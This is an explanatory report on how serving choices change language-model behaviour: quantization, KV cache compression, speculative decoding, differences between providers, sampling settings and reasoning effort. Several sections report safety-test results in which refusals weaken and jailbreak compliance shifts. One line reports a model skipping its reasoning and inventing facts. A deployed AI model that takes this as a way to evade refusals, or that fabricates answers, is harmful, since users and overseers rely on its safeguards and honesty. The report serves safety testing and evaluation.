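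Suppose the original model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. The 4-bit version then gets 30 of those wrong and changes its answer on about 53 of the questions the original got wrong. If a third of those 53 answers become right, it gains 18. Accuracy falls by only 1.2 points, although 48 answers have switched between right and wrong. In the actual tests, more than a third of the changed wrong answers usually became right, which brought the totals even closer.

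Flips were more common on harder tasks. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step school math problems, 12 to 30 percent of answers flipped with two common 8-bit and 4-bit methods. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, 2 to 4 percent flipped. The models tested are now old, and larger ones flipped less, so these percentages may be too high for current models.

Dutta and colleagues found the same weakness in *perplexity*, a common measure of how well a model predicts a text:

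perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of the text's tokens)

If quantization raises the probabilities of some tokens and lowers others, the average can stay the same while the model's replies change.

### Refusals in 4-bit copies

A changed answer doesn't by itself show that quantization has made a model less safe. Kaya tested three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and first measured how much their replies changed at 8 bits, where little precision is lost. A judge model labeled each reply as harmful or not, and the label changed for between 3 and 10 percent of prompts. But the changes went in both directions, and the overall rate of harmful replies moved by about one percentage point or less, which could be chance. Kaya therefore compared rates rather than single answers.

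In one test, Qwen2.5-3B received 562 harmful requests, each with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply already written. An automated judge rated 24.2 percent of the 4-bit version's continuations as harmful, compared with 18.0 percent for the original. Human labels showed a larger increase of 19.4 points, but the 95 percent interval ran from 6 to 33 points. The judge missed some harm, partly because many replies reached the 128-token limit just as they were starting to comply.

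The other main test used 400 *jailbreak* prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get around a model's training. The model wrote the whole reply itself. The 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8 percent, compared with 45.0 percent for the original. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it hadn't become better at recognizing harm. The third model, Qwen3-4B, did not change significantly in either test.

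The number of bits did not predict the size of the shift. The results below are for Qwen2.5-3B in the first test. The third column gives the average loss of log-probability per token on ordinary replies, so a higher number means a worse copy by the usual standard.

| Format | Bits per weight | Loss per token | Change in harmful replies (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 8.50 | 0.000 | +0.7 |
| 4-bit, groups of 32 | 5.00 | 0.108 | +4.1 |
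| Mixed 4- and 6-bit | 4.77 | 0.114 | +8.0 |
| 4-bit, groups of 64 | 4.50 | 0.144 | +6.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | 0.265 | −0.7 |

Converting Qwen2.5-3B to MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, produced the worst copy of the model but didn't make it more harmful. The same format lowered Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with the jailbreak prompts by 16 points.

Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have these effects, and found that the shifts depended on the particular pattern of rounding errors. Shuffling the errors among the weights, or replacing them with random noise, moved the rates by up to several points in either direction, but the average change was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the estimated shift, and scaling them up or down changed behavior roughly in proportion. At half the normal error, Llama-3.2-3B's rate of complying with jailbreaks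 had already fallen by 5.8 points, while its ordinary predictions had hardly changed.

The study covers only small models, and each shift appeared in one model and one kind of test. On the first test, the three models together show no significant change. But other work supports the conclusion that the quantization method matters. Kaya cites an audit by Kadadekar (2026) in which some methods changed refusal rates by up to 57 points, while Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit format, never changed them by more than 3. Q4_K_M also had no significant effect in Kaya's tests, although it uses as many bits per weight as the second format in the table. According to *Silent Alarm* (2026), quantization usually weakens both safety and instruction following, but moderate 4-bit quantization has sometimes preserved or improved a model's trustworthiness.

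### Compressed caches

Compressing the cache can also weaken refusals, even if the weights keep their full precision. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) tested this in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* on eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They took the requests that each model had refused with a 16-bit cache and measured how many it complied with after they compressed the cache.

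With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2 percent of its refusals, while its perplexity rose by only 3 percent. Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90.3 percent at 4 bits. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8 percent at 3 bits and 91.8 percent at 2 bits, so a test at 3 bits would not have predicted the loss at 2 bits. Even the much larger Qwen-2.5-72B lost 98.4 percent at 2 bits.

The most extreme losses may be the least dangerous because they are easy to detect. Qwen-2.5-7B's perplexity was already about 1,800 times higher than normal at 6 bits, so the model was probably writing nonsense, and any quality test would have caught it. Mistral-7B is more worrying because an operator monitoring only perplexity would have seen almost nothing wrong. Some of Mistral-7B's 15.2 percent may be ordinary variation, since the measure counts refusals that turn into compliance but not the reverse.

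A broken model may also refuse safe requests and comply with unsafe ones. With a 2-bit cache, Yi-9B refused 85.2 percent of safe prompts, up from 2.0 percent, and complied with 54.9 percent of the unsafe prompts it had previously refused.

Xu and colleagues also tested compression that operators use. vLLM offers two FP8 formats for the cache. Qwen lost 30.3 percent of its refusals with the format that has a 2-bit fraction and 7.1 percent with the one that has a 3-bit fraction. It lost only 0.2 percent with a simulated 8-bit cache that had evenly spaced values, so "8-bit cache" is too vague a description for a safety test. The official setups for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 use the format with the 3-bit fraction. Those models may not lose refusals, because Qwen was unusually sensitive.

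Outliers explain much of the difference between models. Each key or value vector has many entries, called *channels*, and a few of them, the outliers, have a much wider range than the others. If all channels share one scale, the wide ones determine it and the narrow ones lose most of their detail, like the weight of 0.12 above. A model whose refusals depend on narrow channels can therefore stop refusing. Giving each channel its own scale should restore the refusals, but it helps little if they depend on the wide channels.

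To find out which case applies, the researchers compress the most sensitive layer in both ways and calculate

PCR = 1 − (refusals lost with separate scales / refusals lost with one scale)

If separate scales reduce the loss from 40 to 4 percent, PCR is 0.9, so finer scales are probably the right repair. If PCR is low, the operator should leave the sensitive layers uncompressed. In some models, the damage is spread over so many layers that repairing one is not enough. The full procedure takes about 35 minutes of GPU time and has recovered up to 97 percent of the lost refusals.

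### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding, in which the large model checks tokens proposed by a small draft model, makes a server faster without lowering its precision. Let q(x) be the draft model's probability for token x and p(x) the large model's, both after temperature and top-p. The standard rule accepts a proposed token with probability

min(1, p(x) / q(x))

After a rejection, the server discards the rest of the draft. It then draws a replacement for the rejected token from a distribution in which each token's probability is proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)).

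Suppose the large model gives tokens A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the draft model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The draft model proposes A 80 percent of the time, and the server accepts it with probability 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, so A appears in 60 percent of cases. The draft model proposes B in another 20 percent of cases, and the server always accepts it. In the last 20 percent, the server rejects A and samples from the remainder, which contains only B. B therefore appears in 40 percent of cases, which matches the large model's probability.

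The same reasoning works for any vocabulary. The server proposes and accepts x with probability q(x) · min(1, p(x)/q(x)), which equals min(p(x), q(x)). The total probability of a rejection is the sum of max(0, p − q) over all tokens. This is also the number that the remainder is divided by, so it cancels out, and replacements contribute max(0, p(x) − q(x)). Adding the two gives

min(p(x), q(x)) + max(0, p(x) − q(x)) = p(x)

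A poor draft model therefore makes the server slower but does not change the probabilities of its replies. An individual reply can still change, even with a fixed seed, because the server uses the random numbers differently.

The guarantee fails if the server uses the wrong probabilities. Suppose a bug makes the draft model propose A 90 percent of the time while the server still calculates with 80 percent. A then appears in 67.5 percent of replies instead of 60. Some servers deliberately give up the guarantee by using looser acceptance rules to gain speed. Rounding can cause small differences too, because the large model checks several tokens at once instead of generating them one by one.

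The rule also can't correct errors in the large model's own probabilities. Xu and colleagues used Qwen with a 4-bit cache to check a draft model's tokens, and its refusal rate fell from 63.2 percent to zero. The server accepted 23.5 percent of the proposed tokens. That rate is plausible, so Z.ai's alarm for corrupted caches, which relies on unusual acceptance rates, might have missed this failure.

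### One model from several companies

Anyone with enough hardware can serve an open-weight model, and several companies often sell access to the same one. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and Artificial Analysis soon ran the 2025 AIME mathematics test 32 times on each of eleven providers. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reported median scores of 93.3 percent for six providers, 80 percent for Microsoft Azure, and 36.7 percent for CompactifAI, which sells heavily compressed models.

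Azure's lower score came from a serving bug, not reduced precision. A Microsoft engineer explained that an old version of vLLM had ignored the reasoning effort set in each request and run everything at medium instead of high. After the fix, Azure also scored 93.3 percent. Compression probably explains much of CompactifAI's result, but nobody has published a test that isolates its effect.

Amazon's Bedrock service also trailed on other tests. Nils Durner notes on his blog that it was initially 4.9 percent behind the best provider on IFBench, a test of instruction following, and 6.3 points behind on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The scores later improved.

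Such small gaps need cautious interpretation. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that gpt-oss scored between 74 and 80 percent on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures. Because the benchmark has only 198 questions, these differences were not statistically significant.

In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced an index that compares each provider with a reference installation of the official weights. It counts tool calling, difficult academic questions and reasoning over long documents equally. A score of 100 percent means the provider matches the reference. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern* lists percentages for the providers of gpt-oss-120b, apparently their scores on this index, and the table shows some of them.

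| Provider | Score | Tokens per second | Context window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 101% | 105 | 131,000 |
| SambaNova | 98% | 710 | 131,000 |
| DeepInfra, slower version | 97% | 45 | 131,000 |
| Cerebras | 87% | 1,851 | 131,000 |
| DeepInfra, faster version | 84% | 180 | 131,000 |
| Google | 72% | 423 | 131,000 |
| Cloudflare | 70% | 118 | 116,000 |

DeepInfra sells two versions of the same model, and the faster one scores 13 points lower. SambaNova is far faster than either and nearly matches the reference, so speed doesn't have to reduce accuracy. Cloudflare's smaller context window may partly explain its low score, because the questions on long documents take up about 100,000 tokens and leave the model little room to reason. Google scores almost as low with a full-sized window, so its low score must have another cause.

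Tool calling accounts for part of the spread. Some providers of gpt-oss-120b scored 22 percent on the tool-calling test, while the reference scored 37 percent. If such a provider matched the reference on the other two tests, its index score would be about 86 percent, so a score near 70 requires a larger loss on tool calling or losses on the other tests. Artificial Analysis also found that some providers' models produced far fewer reasoning tokens at the same effort setting.

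For GLM-5.2, the main problem was the limit on output length. The providers with the lowest limits cut the model off before it finished reasoning, and scored at most half the reference result on the academic questions. Most providers of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference, so large differences between providers are not inevitable.

### Templates, parsers and precision

Problems with tool calling had appeared earlier with the Kimi K2 model. Moonshot AI wrote a test that sends the same prompts to its own service and another company's, then compares the tool calls (EvalScope, *K2-Vendor-Verifier*). *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites results in which some companies reached only 61 to 72 percent similarity. Moonshot also sells access to the model, so it benefits when competitors look unreliable, but others can run the test.

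vLLM's repair of its own Kimi K2 installation helps to separate the causes. Besides the missing marker, the chat template had trouble with empty messages. vLLM converted an empty message into a list, and the template inserted the list's program code into the prompt as if it were text.

vLLM's parser also lost some tool calls. Kimi K2 normally labels a search call "functions.search:2", but it sometimes wrote "search:2" when similar labels appeared earlier in the conversation. The parser then discarded the whole call, even if everything else in it was correct. Moonshot's service avoids the problem by correcting old labels before passing them to the model.

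The repairs did not change the model's precision, but they raised the number of tool calls it attempted from 248 to 1,325. That is about as many as on Moonshot's service, so the faulty prompts explain nearly all the missing calls. However, 318 of the calls made after the repairs were invalid, compared with none on Moonshot's service, partly because vLLM had no equivalent of Moonshot's Enforcer.

Wrong settings are another common cause. When users reported strange benchmark scores for a later model, Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI traced a significant share of them to incorrect decoding parameters. It also found widespread differences between its own service and those of other companies, but did not publish how much each cause contributed.

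The effect of precision is the hardest to isolate from outside. Artificial Analysis lists quantization as one possible reason for a low score on the academic questions, along with output limits and reduced reasoning effort. To attribute a lower score to precision, a tester would have to change the number format while keeping the template, parser, limits and settings the same. Moonshot uses long AIME answers to look for quantization and cache faults because short tests can miss them.

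Artificial Analysis does not test refusals, so a provider could also match the reference on accuracy but refuse different requests. Durner ran security evaluations of gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model, on a consumer graphics card with Hugging Face's software and on a data-center GPU with vLLM. The results sometimes differed by 10 points or more. Both the chip and the software changed, so it is unclear which was responsible.

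## Temperature and other sampling settings

A company can serve a model's official weights at full precision and still change the model's replies through the *sampling settings*, which control how the decoder uses the model's probabilities to choose each token. These settings matter most for the *tail* of the distribution, the thousands of tokens that each have a very small probability.

### What each setting does to the tail

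Suppose that at a temperature of 1, the most likely token has a probability of 0.99 and each of 10,000 other tokens has a probability of one in a million. Together, these tail tokens have a probability of 1 percent. At a temperature of 0.7, their share falls to about 0.003 percent. At 1.5, each tail token becomes about 100 times more likely relative to the most likely one, so their share rises to 50 percent.

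Real models also produce unusable output at high temperatures. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), which compares models with human cultural norms, most models were incoherent at a temperature of 2.0. At 1.5, the open-weight models wrote readable text but broke the required format so often that the researchers had to skip more than 70 percent of the replies.

Top-k and top-p limit this damage by removing unlikely tokens. A *minimum-probability cutoff*, or min-p, does the same by removing every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. The table shows how many tokens each rule keeps in the example above and in a context with 200 equally good continuations.

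| Rule | One token at 0.99, 10,000 at one in a million | 200 tokens at 0.005 each |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 1 | 190 |
| Min-p, fraction 0.05 | 1 | 200 |

Two services with the same listed settings can also behave differently because serving engines apply the steps in different orders. In the first context, an engine that applies a top-p of 0.95 and then a temperature of 1.5 keeps only the most likely token. An engine that applies the temperature first also keeps about 9,000 tail tokens.

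*Repetition penalties* lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared. A common version divides positive logits by a factor such as 1.2 and multiplies negative ones by the same factor. If a repeated token has a logit of 6 and the only other candidate has a logit of 5, the penalty lowers the repeated token's probability from 73 to 50 percent. Unlike the other settings, a repetition penalty can change which token ranks first, so it also affects greedy decoding. It can damage code, where brackets and variable names have to repeat.

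Small changes per token add up over a long reply. Suppose a top-p of 0.99 removes exactly 1 percent of the probability at every step. Without that cutoff, only 0.7 percent of 500-token replies (0.99^500) would contain none of the removed tokens. If the cutoff removed 0.1 percent instead, as with a top-p of 0.999, the figure would be 61 percent. At most steps the removed probability is probably much smaller, and many unlikely tokens are harmless, so the actual effect on quality is weaker than these figures suggest.

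### Why a test at temperature zero can miss rare behavior

Suppose a harmful request leads to one decisive step, where the first token of a refusal has a probability of 0.88 and the first token of an unsafe answer has 0.12. Greedy decoding always picks the refusal, while ten samples at a temperature of 1 show the unsafe answer at least once with probability

1 − 0.88^10 ≈ 0.72

| Temperature | Chance of the unsafe token | Seen at least once in ten samples | Expected unsafe replies per million requests |
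|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.0013 | 1.3% | 1,300 |
| 0.7 | 0.055 | 43% | 55,000 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 72% | 120,000 |

The calculation assumes that these two tokens are the only options, that the choice between them determines whether the reply is unsafe, and that the samples are independent. It also assumes that no cutoff applies, since a top-p of 0.85 would remove the unsafe token. The last column is for a million copies of this request. Real users mostly send harmless requests, so a real service would produce far fewer unsafe replies.

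An expected count is also different from a probability. If each reply has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, a million requests produce one harmful reply on average, but the chance of seeing at least one is only 63 percent. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as equal in a footnote, though its experiment does not depend on this.

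In one experiment, five open-weight models received 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Each model answered every request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at a temperature of 1, and an automated judge decided which replies were harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
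| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Greedy decoding made Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe, but repeated sampling separated them by 10 points.

The right-hand column is very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63 percent of requests would appear to have a harmful reply even if the model never wrote one. The judge can't have been that unreliable on Olmo's replies, because it flagged replies to only 17.9 percent of the requests, but it may have made more mistakes with other models.

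Drawing 10,000 replies per request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues also tested *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal state to make harmful replies more common, sample from this altered version, and then correct for the change:

estimated risk = (1/k) Σ_i h(x_i) · p(x_i) / q(x_i)

Here k is the number of samples, and h(x_i) is 1 if reply x_i is harmful and 0 otherwise. The reply has probability p(x_i) under the original model and q(x_i) under the altered version. Suppose each harmful reply is 1,000 times more likely under the altered version, which raises their total probability from 0.0001 to 0.1. About 50 of 500 samples from the altered version would be harmful, and each would count as 0.001. The estimate is then 50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's probability of a harmful reply.

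In the experiments, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition, but it requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have. Even an accurate estimate applies only to one wording, because harmless rewording sometimes changed the risk by several orders of magnitude. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate the risk for many requests and study how the highest risk grows with the number of requests. They forecast it for up to 1,000 times more requests than they tested.

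### Refusals that change with the seed

At temperatures above zero, changing only the random seed can turn a refusal into an answer. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received every prompt with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 replies. A judge model labeled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of prompts received more than one label across the 20 combinations of temperature and seed.

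The next table gives the share of prompts whose label changed between seeds at a fixed temperature.

| Temperature | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 4.9% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 9.9% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 11.3% | 16.8% |
| 1 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 12.6% | 19.4% |

Seeds have no effect on greedy decoding, so the changes at temperature zero must come from rounding or the judge. The judge ran at temperature 1, and for 9 prompts it gave different labels to identical replies from Qwen2.5-7B.

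Many of the other changes were minor shifts between refusal and partial compliance. Counting partial compliance as refusal lowers the average share of prompts with changing labels, across all combinations, from 24.9 to 11.4 percent. The unstable prompts were also concentrated in areas where the right answer is unclear. For Llama, 89 percent of the 112 prompts about copyrighted text were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm.

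A higher temperature made refusals less consistent but didn't make compliance more common overall. The full compliance rate was lowest (3.0 percent) at a temperature of 1, perhaps because some replies were too incoherent to help. Larsen recommends low temperatures for safety-critical uses. This makes behavior more predictable, but that isn't always safer, because greedy decoding will almost always produce the model's most likely reply, even if it is harmful.

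Larsen also recommends at least three samples per prompt. At a temperature of 1, a single reply from Llama had the same label as the majority of five replies for 90.3 percent of prompts, and the majority label of three replies matched for 94.8 percent. But this measure counts a prompt with four refusals and one harmful answer as a refusal. Three samples may be enough to learn how a model usually responds but are far too few to find rare failures.

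Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, found a similar difference between overall rates and individual prompts. They ran 5,694 safety prompts at a temperature of 0.2, first with 5 replies per prompt and then, in a separate run, with 150 per prompt.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
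| Unsafe replies, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with an unsafe reply, 5 per prompt | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with an unsafe reply, 150 per prompt | 1,554 | 290 |

Five replies per prompt were enough to estimate the overall failure rate, but they missed about half of Qwen's failing prompts and more than two-thirds of Gemma's. Some of the additional failures may be judging errors, since the automated judge agreed with a human on only 80 percent of 200 replies.

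The researchers then used each prompt's wording and its results in the short run to predict which apparently safe prompts were likely to have failures that the short run missed. For Qwen, the tenth of these prompts with the highest predicted risk accounted for 25.4 percent of the missed failures. A tester with a limited budget could start there, but most of the missed failures were among the other prompts.

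### Accuracy, consistency and diversity

Temperature often has little effect on average accuracy. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures of 0 and 1 on 1,094 questions about little-known subjects, with everything else fixed. For four models with about 31 to 120 billion parameters, the share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point. None of the changes was statistically significant, and the models' ranking stayed the same.

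Weaker models can be more sensitive. In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), most models' scores changed by no more than 0.02 over the same range, but the older Falcon-7B's score fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on one dataset.

A model's answers can vary between runs even when its accuracy is stable. *LLM4Trust* (2026) ran each setting five times and found more consistent answers at lower temperatures, but no clear link between temperature and accuracy. How much temperature affects consistency depends on the model. In *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025), GPT models stayed consistent as the temperature rose from 0 to 1.5, while Mistral Large's consistency across three runs fell from 0.911 to 0.611 on one task.

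Users sometimes want more varied replies. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that when models simulate survey respondents, a low temperature can make nearly all the simulated respondents choose the same option, while a high one produces more invalid answers. Temperature is also an imprecise way to add variety. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) found that an OLMo model matched the variety of its training data only at a temperature of about 1.9, and its text then resembled that data less closely. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model reasoning in several languages at a temperature of 1 produced about as much variety as it did in English at 2.

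Variety also helps when a program can check many attempts and keep a correct one. The best temperature then depends on the question and the number of attempts. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) calculated the ideal mix of temperatures for such tasks and found that it usually gave only a modest gain over a single temperature tuned to the number of attempts.

### Who controls the settings

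Developers who run open-weight models can choose any of these settings, but the companies that sell the leading closed models increasingly make the choice themselves. Anthropic, for example, has restricted the settings in steps. From August 2025, developers could set either temperature or top-p for Claude Opus 4.1, but not both, according to Anthropic's *Release Notes*. By Claude Fable 5.1, changing either setting from its default returned an error, according to the software company LiteLLM. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k.

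Whether developers can set a temperature for an OpenAI model can depend on the model's reasoning effort setting. Braintrust, which sells tools for testing AI applications, advises developers to send a temperature to GPT-5.1 and later models only when the effort is "none", and never to earlier GPT-5 models. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra does not support "none", and LiteLLM reports that OpenAI rejects requests to Astra that include a temperature. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do support "none", so developers may still be able to set a temperature for them.

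Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0, because lower values may cause loops or worse reasoning on difficult mathematical problems. Some later Gemini models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, ignore the temperature, top-p and top-k in a request.

An ignored setting can mislead a tester more than a rejected one. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, ignores all three settings for Claude Opus 4.7. A tester who asks for temperature zero gets an ordinary reply instead of an error, so they may report a sampled result as a greedy one.

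Fixed settings help safety testing because testers and users get the same sampling rules. But testers can no longer lower the temperature to check the most likely reply or raise it to make rare replies more common. The company could also change a hidden default even if the developer's request stays the same.

### Samples, settings and error bars

Safety testers should use the settings that users will get and report all of them, including defaults. Broadwater and Broadwater reported their temperature and length limit, but left top-p, top-k and the repetition penalty at the provider's defaults and did not record the provider's number format or hardware. Someone repeating their test later might therefore test a different configuration. Testers should also choose and report the judge model's settings carefully, since its temperature can add noise.

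Testers should also report how much risk a clean result leaves open. If n independent samples show no failure, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure probability is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n for large n

After 10 samples with no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26 percent. After 300, it could still be as high as 1 percent, or 10,000 failures in a million identical requests.

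For a whole benchmark, the error bars have to account for the fact that replies to the same prompt tend to be similar. With n prompts and k replies to each, the standard error of the overall failure rate is

√((V_between + V_within / k) / n)

V_between is the variance in failure probability across prompts, and V_within is the average variance among replies to the same prompt. Suppose a test has 500 prompts with 10 replies each, and 10 percent of the replies are unsafe. Treating all 5,000 replies as independent gives a 95 percent margin of error of 0.8 percentage points. But if 50 prompts always fail and the other 450 never do, the extra replies add no information, and the correct margin is 2.6 points. More replies per prompt help find rare failures, but estimating the overall rate precisely usually requires more prompts.

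## Reasoning effort and automatic model selection

Anthropic and OpenAI no longer let developers set the temperature on several of their newest models, but developers can still choose the reasoning effort, which affects the quality, price and speed of the answer. Some products also select the model automatically, so one product name can cover several sets of weights.

### Three ways to control thinking

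The most common control for reasoning effort is a word such as "low" or "high" that the developer sends with the request. In OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, the chat template writes this word into the system message. During training, the models learned to reason briefly after "low" and at length after "high". If the serving engine drops the word, as Azure's did in August 2025, the model still answers and no error appears.

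Developers rarely publish how they train this response. One simple method would subtract a penalty for every reasoning token and make the penalty smaller at higher effort:

reward = a − λ_e · n

Here a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, n is the number of reasoning tokens in thousands, and λ_e is the penalty at effort level e. Suppose the chance of a correct answer is 50 percent without reasoning, 70 percent after 1,000 tokens, 75 percent after 2,000 and 76 percent after 3,000. With a penalty of 0.1, the expected reward is highest after 1,000 tokens, because the next thousand would add 0.05 for accuracy and subtract 0.1. With a penalty of 0.02, it is highest after 2,000 tokens. A model trained this way would still think briefly about easy questions at high effort, because more tokens would not improve its answers.

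A *thinking budget* is a cap on reasoning tokens. When the model reaches the cap, the server ends the reasoning, and the model must answer from what it has worked out so far. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models support thinking budgets. A cap of 8,000 tokens has no effect on a question that needs 1,500, but it can interrupt a long proof.

In the third method, the model determines how much to reason. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* says that Anthropic's adaptive thinking allocates reasoning tokens to each task according to how difficult the model infers it to be. The effort setting generally raises or lowers the amount of reasoning but doesn't fix it. Even at high effort, the model can misjudge a task, as Claude apparently did in April 2026 when it skipped reasoning and invented facts. A record of the effort setting would not have shown that Claude had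 skipped reasoning.

The effort setting can also affect more than reasoning. Artificial Analysis (2026) lists one version of Claude Opus 4.7 as "Non-reasoning, high", so the setting still applies when reasoning is off. In that case, it presumably affects the length of the visible text and the number of tool calls. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, has an "ultra" mode that delegates work to several agents, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. This mode also changes the harness, although a user may think of it as one more step up in effort.

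### Choosing a default

Anthropic describes its effort levels as points on a *test-time-compute curve*, which plots the quality of a model's answers against the computation used to produce them. The company picks several points that give users a useful range of options and chooses one as the default for each product.

The curve usually gets flatter as thinking time increases, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes. ARC Prize is a nonprofit that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles and games. Grok 4.6, released in August 2026 by the company formerly known as xAI, is a clear example. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs K2-V2* gives its score on the Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, and the average cost of a task:

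| Effort | Score | Cost per task | Extra cost per additional point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 35 | $0.48 | – |
| Medium | 43 | $1.50 | $0.13 |
| High | 44 | $1.86 | $0.36 |
| Xhigh | 44 | $2.32 | no gain in the rounded score |

Grok 4.7's score also levelled off on version 4.3.2 of the index, rising from 42 at low effort to 46 at high and staying there at xhigh. These scores can't be compared with those from other versions of the index, such as the 31 that Artificial Analysis gives Grok 4.6 at xhigh on a later version.

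Medium effort looks like a sensible default for Grok 4.6 if the user's work resembles the average task in the index, though an average can hide a large loss on the hardest tasks. Claude Code's lower default of March 2026 also looked acceptable in internal tests, but Anthropic reversed it after complaints.

The best default also differs between models. After that reversal, Anthropic set Claude Code's default to xhigh for Opus 4.7 and to high for its other models. In a post quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the AI commentator thezvi, Anthropic recommended high for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, and claimed that it often beat earlier models' xhigh results even at low or medium effort. By November, Anthropic was recommending medium effort for most tasks with Opus 5.5, according to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. A developer who moves to a new model and accepts the recommended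 effort therefore often changes both the model and the effort level, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects.

Effort levels with the same name aren't equivalent across companies either. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5.5 at medium effort scored the same on its index as Claude Opus 4.7 at max. Running the whole index cost about $1,200 with GPT-5.5 and $4,800 with Claude. A rule that requires testing "at high effort" would mean very different amounts of computation for these two models.

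### When more effort does not help

The table shows results for two Claude models. ARC-AGI-2 is ARC Prize's set of visual puzzles, and Vibe Code Bench is a programming benchmark from the testing company Vals.ai.

| Effort | Opus 4.8, ARC-AGI-2 | Opus 5, ARC-AGI-2 | Opus 5, Vibe Code Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.2% ($1.68 per task) | – | 76.7% |
| Medium | 71.7% ($2.39) | – | 82.0% |
| High | 72.1% ($2.74) | 88.3% | 89.8% |
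| Xhigh | – | – | 88.3% |
| Max | not completed | 90.4% | 88.4% |

The Opus 4.8 results come from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. The run at max effort failed because API requests timed out. Very long thinking can therefore make a model less reliable in practice, even if it would have improved the answers.

The Decoder reports that Opus 5 did slightly worse on Vibe Code Bench at the two highest effort settings than at "high." The difference of about 1.5 points may be chance, but it fits reports from users. In *Claude Opus 5*, Thezvi mentions several suggestions that using less effort than expected can help with Opus 5. He also cites Anthropic's view that the model spends time on unproductive checks of its own work and tends to over-engineer. More thinking time gives it more opportunity to do both.

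Effort settings with similar total scores can also differ in which questions they get right. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists results for 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Opus 5 did better overall at max effort, but failed three puzzles that it had solved at high effort.

The least regular results come from ARC-AGI-3, in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, using ARC Prize's standard harness:

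| Effort | Score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 |

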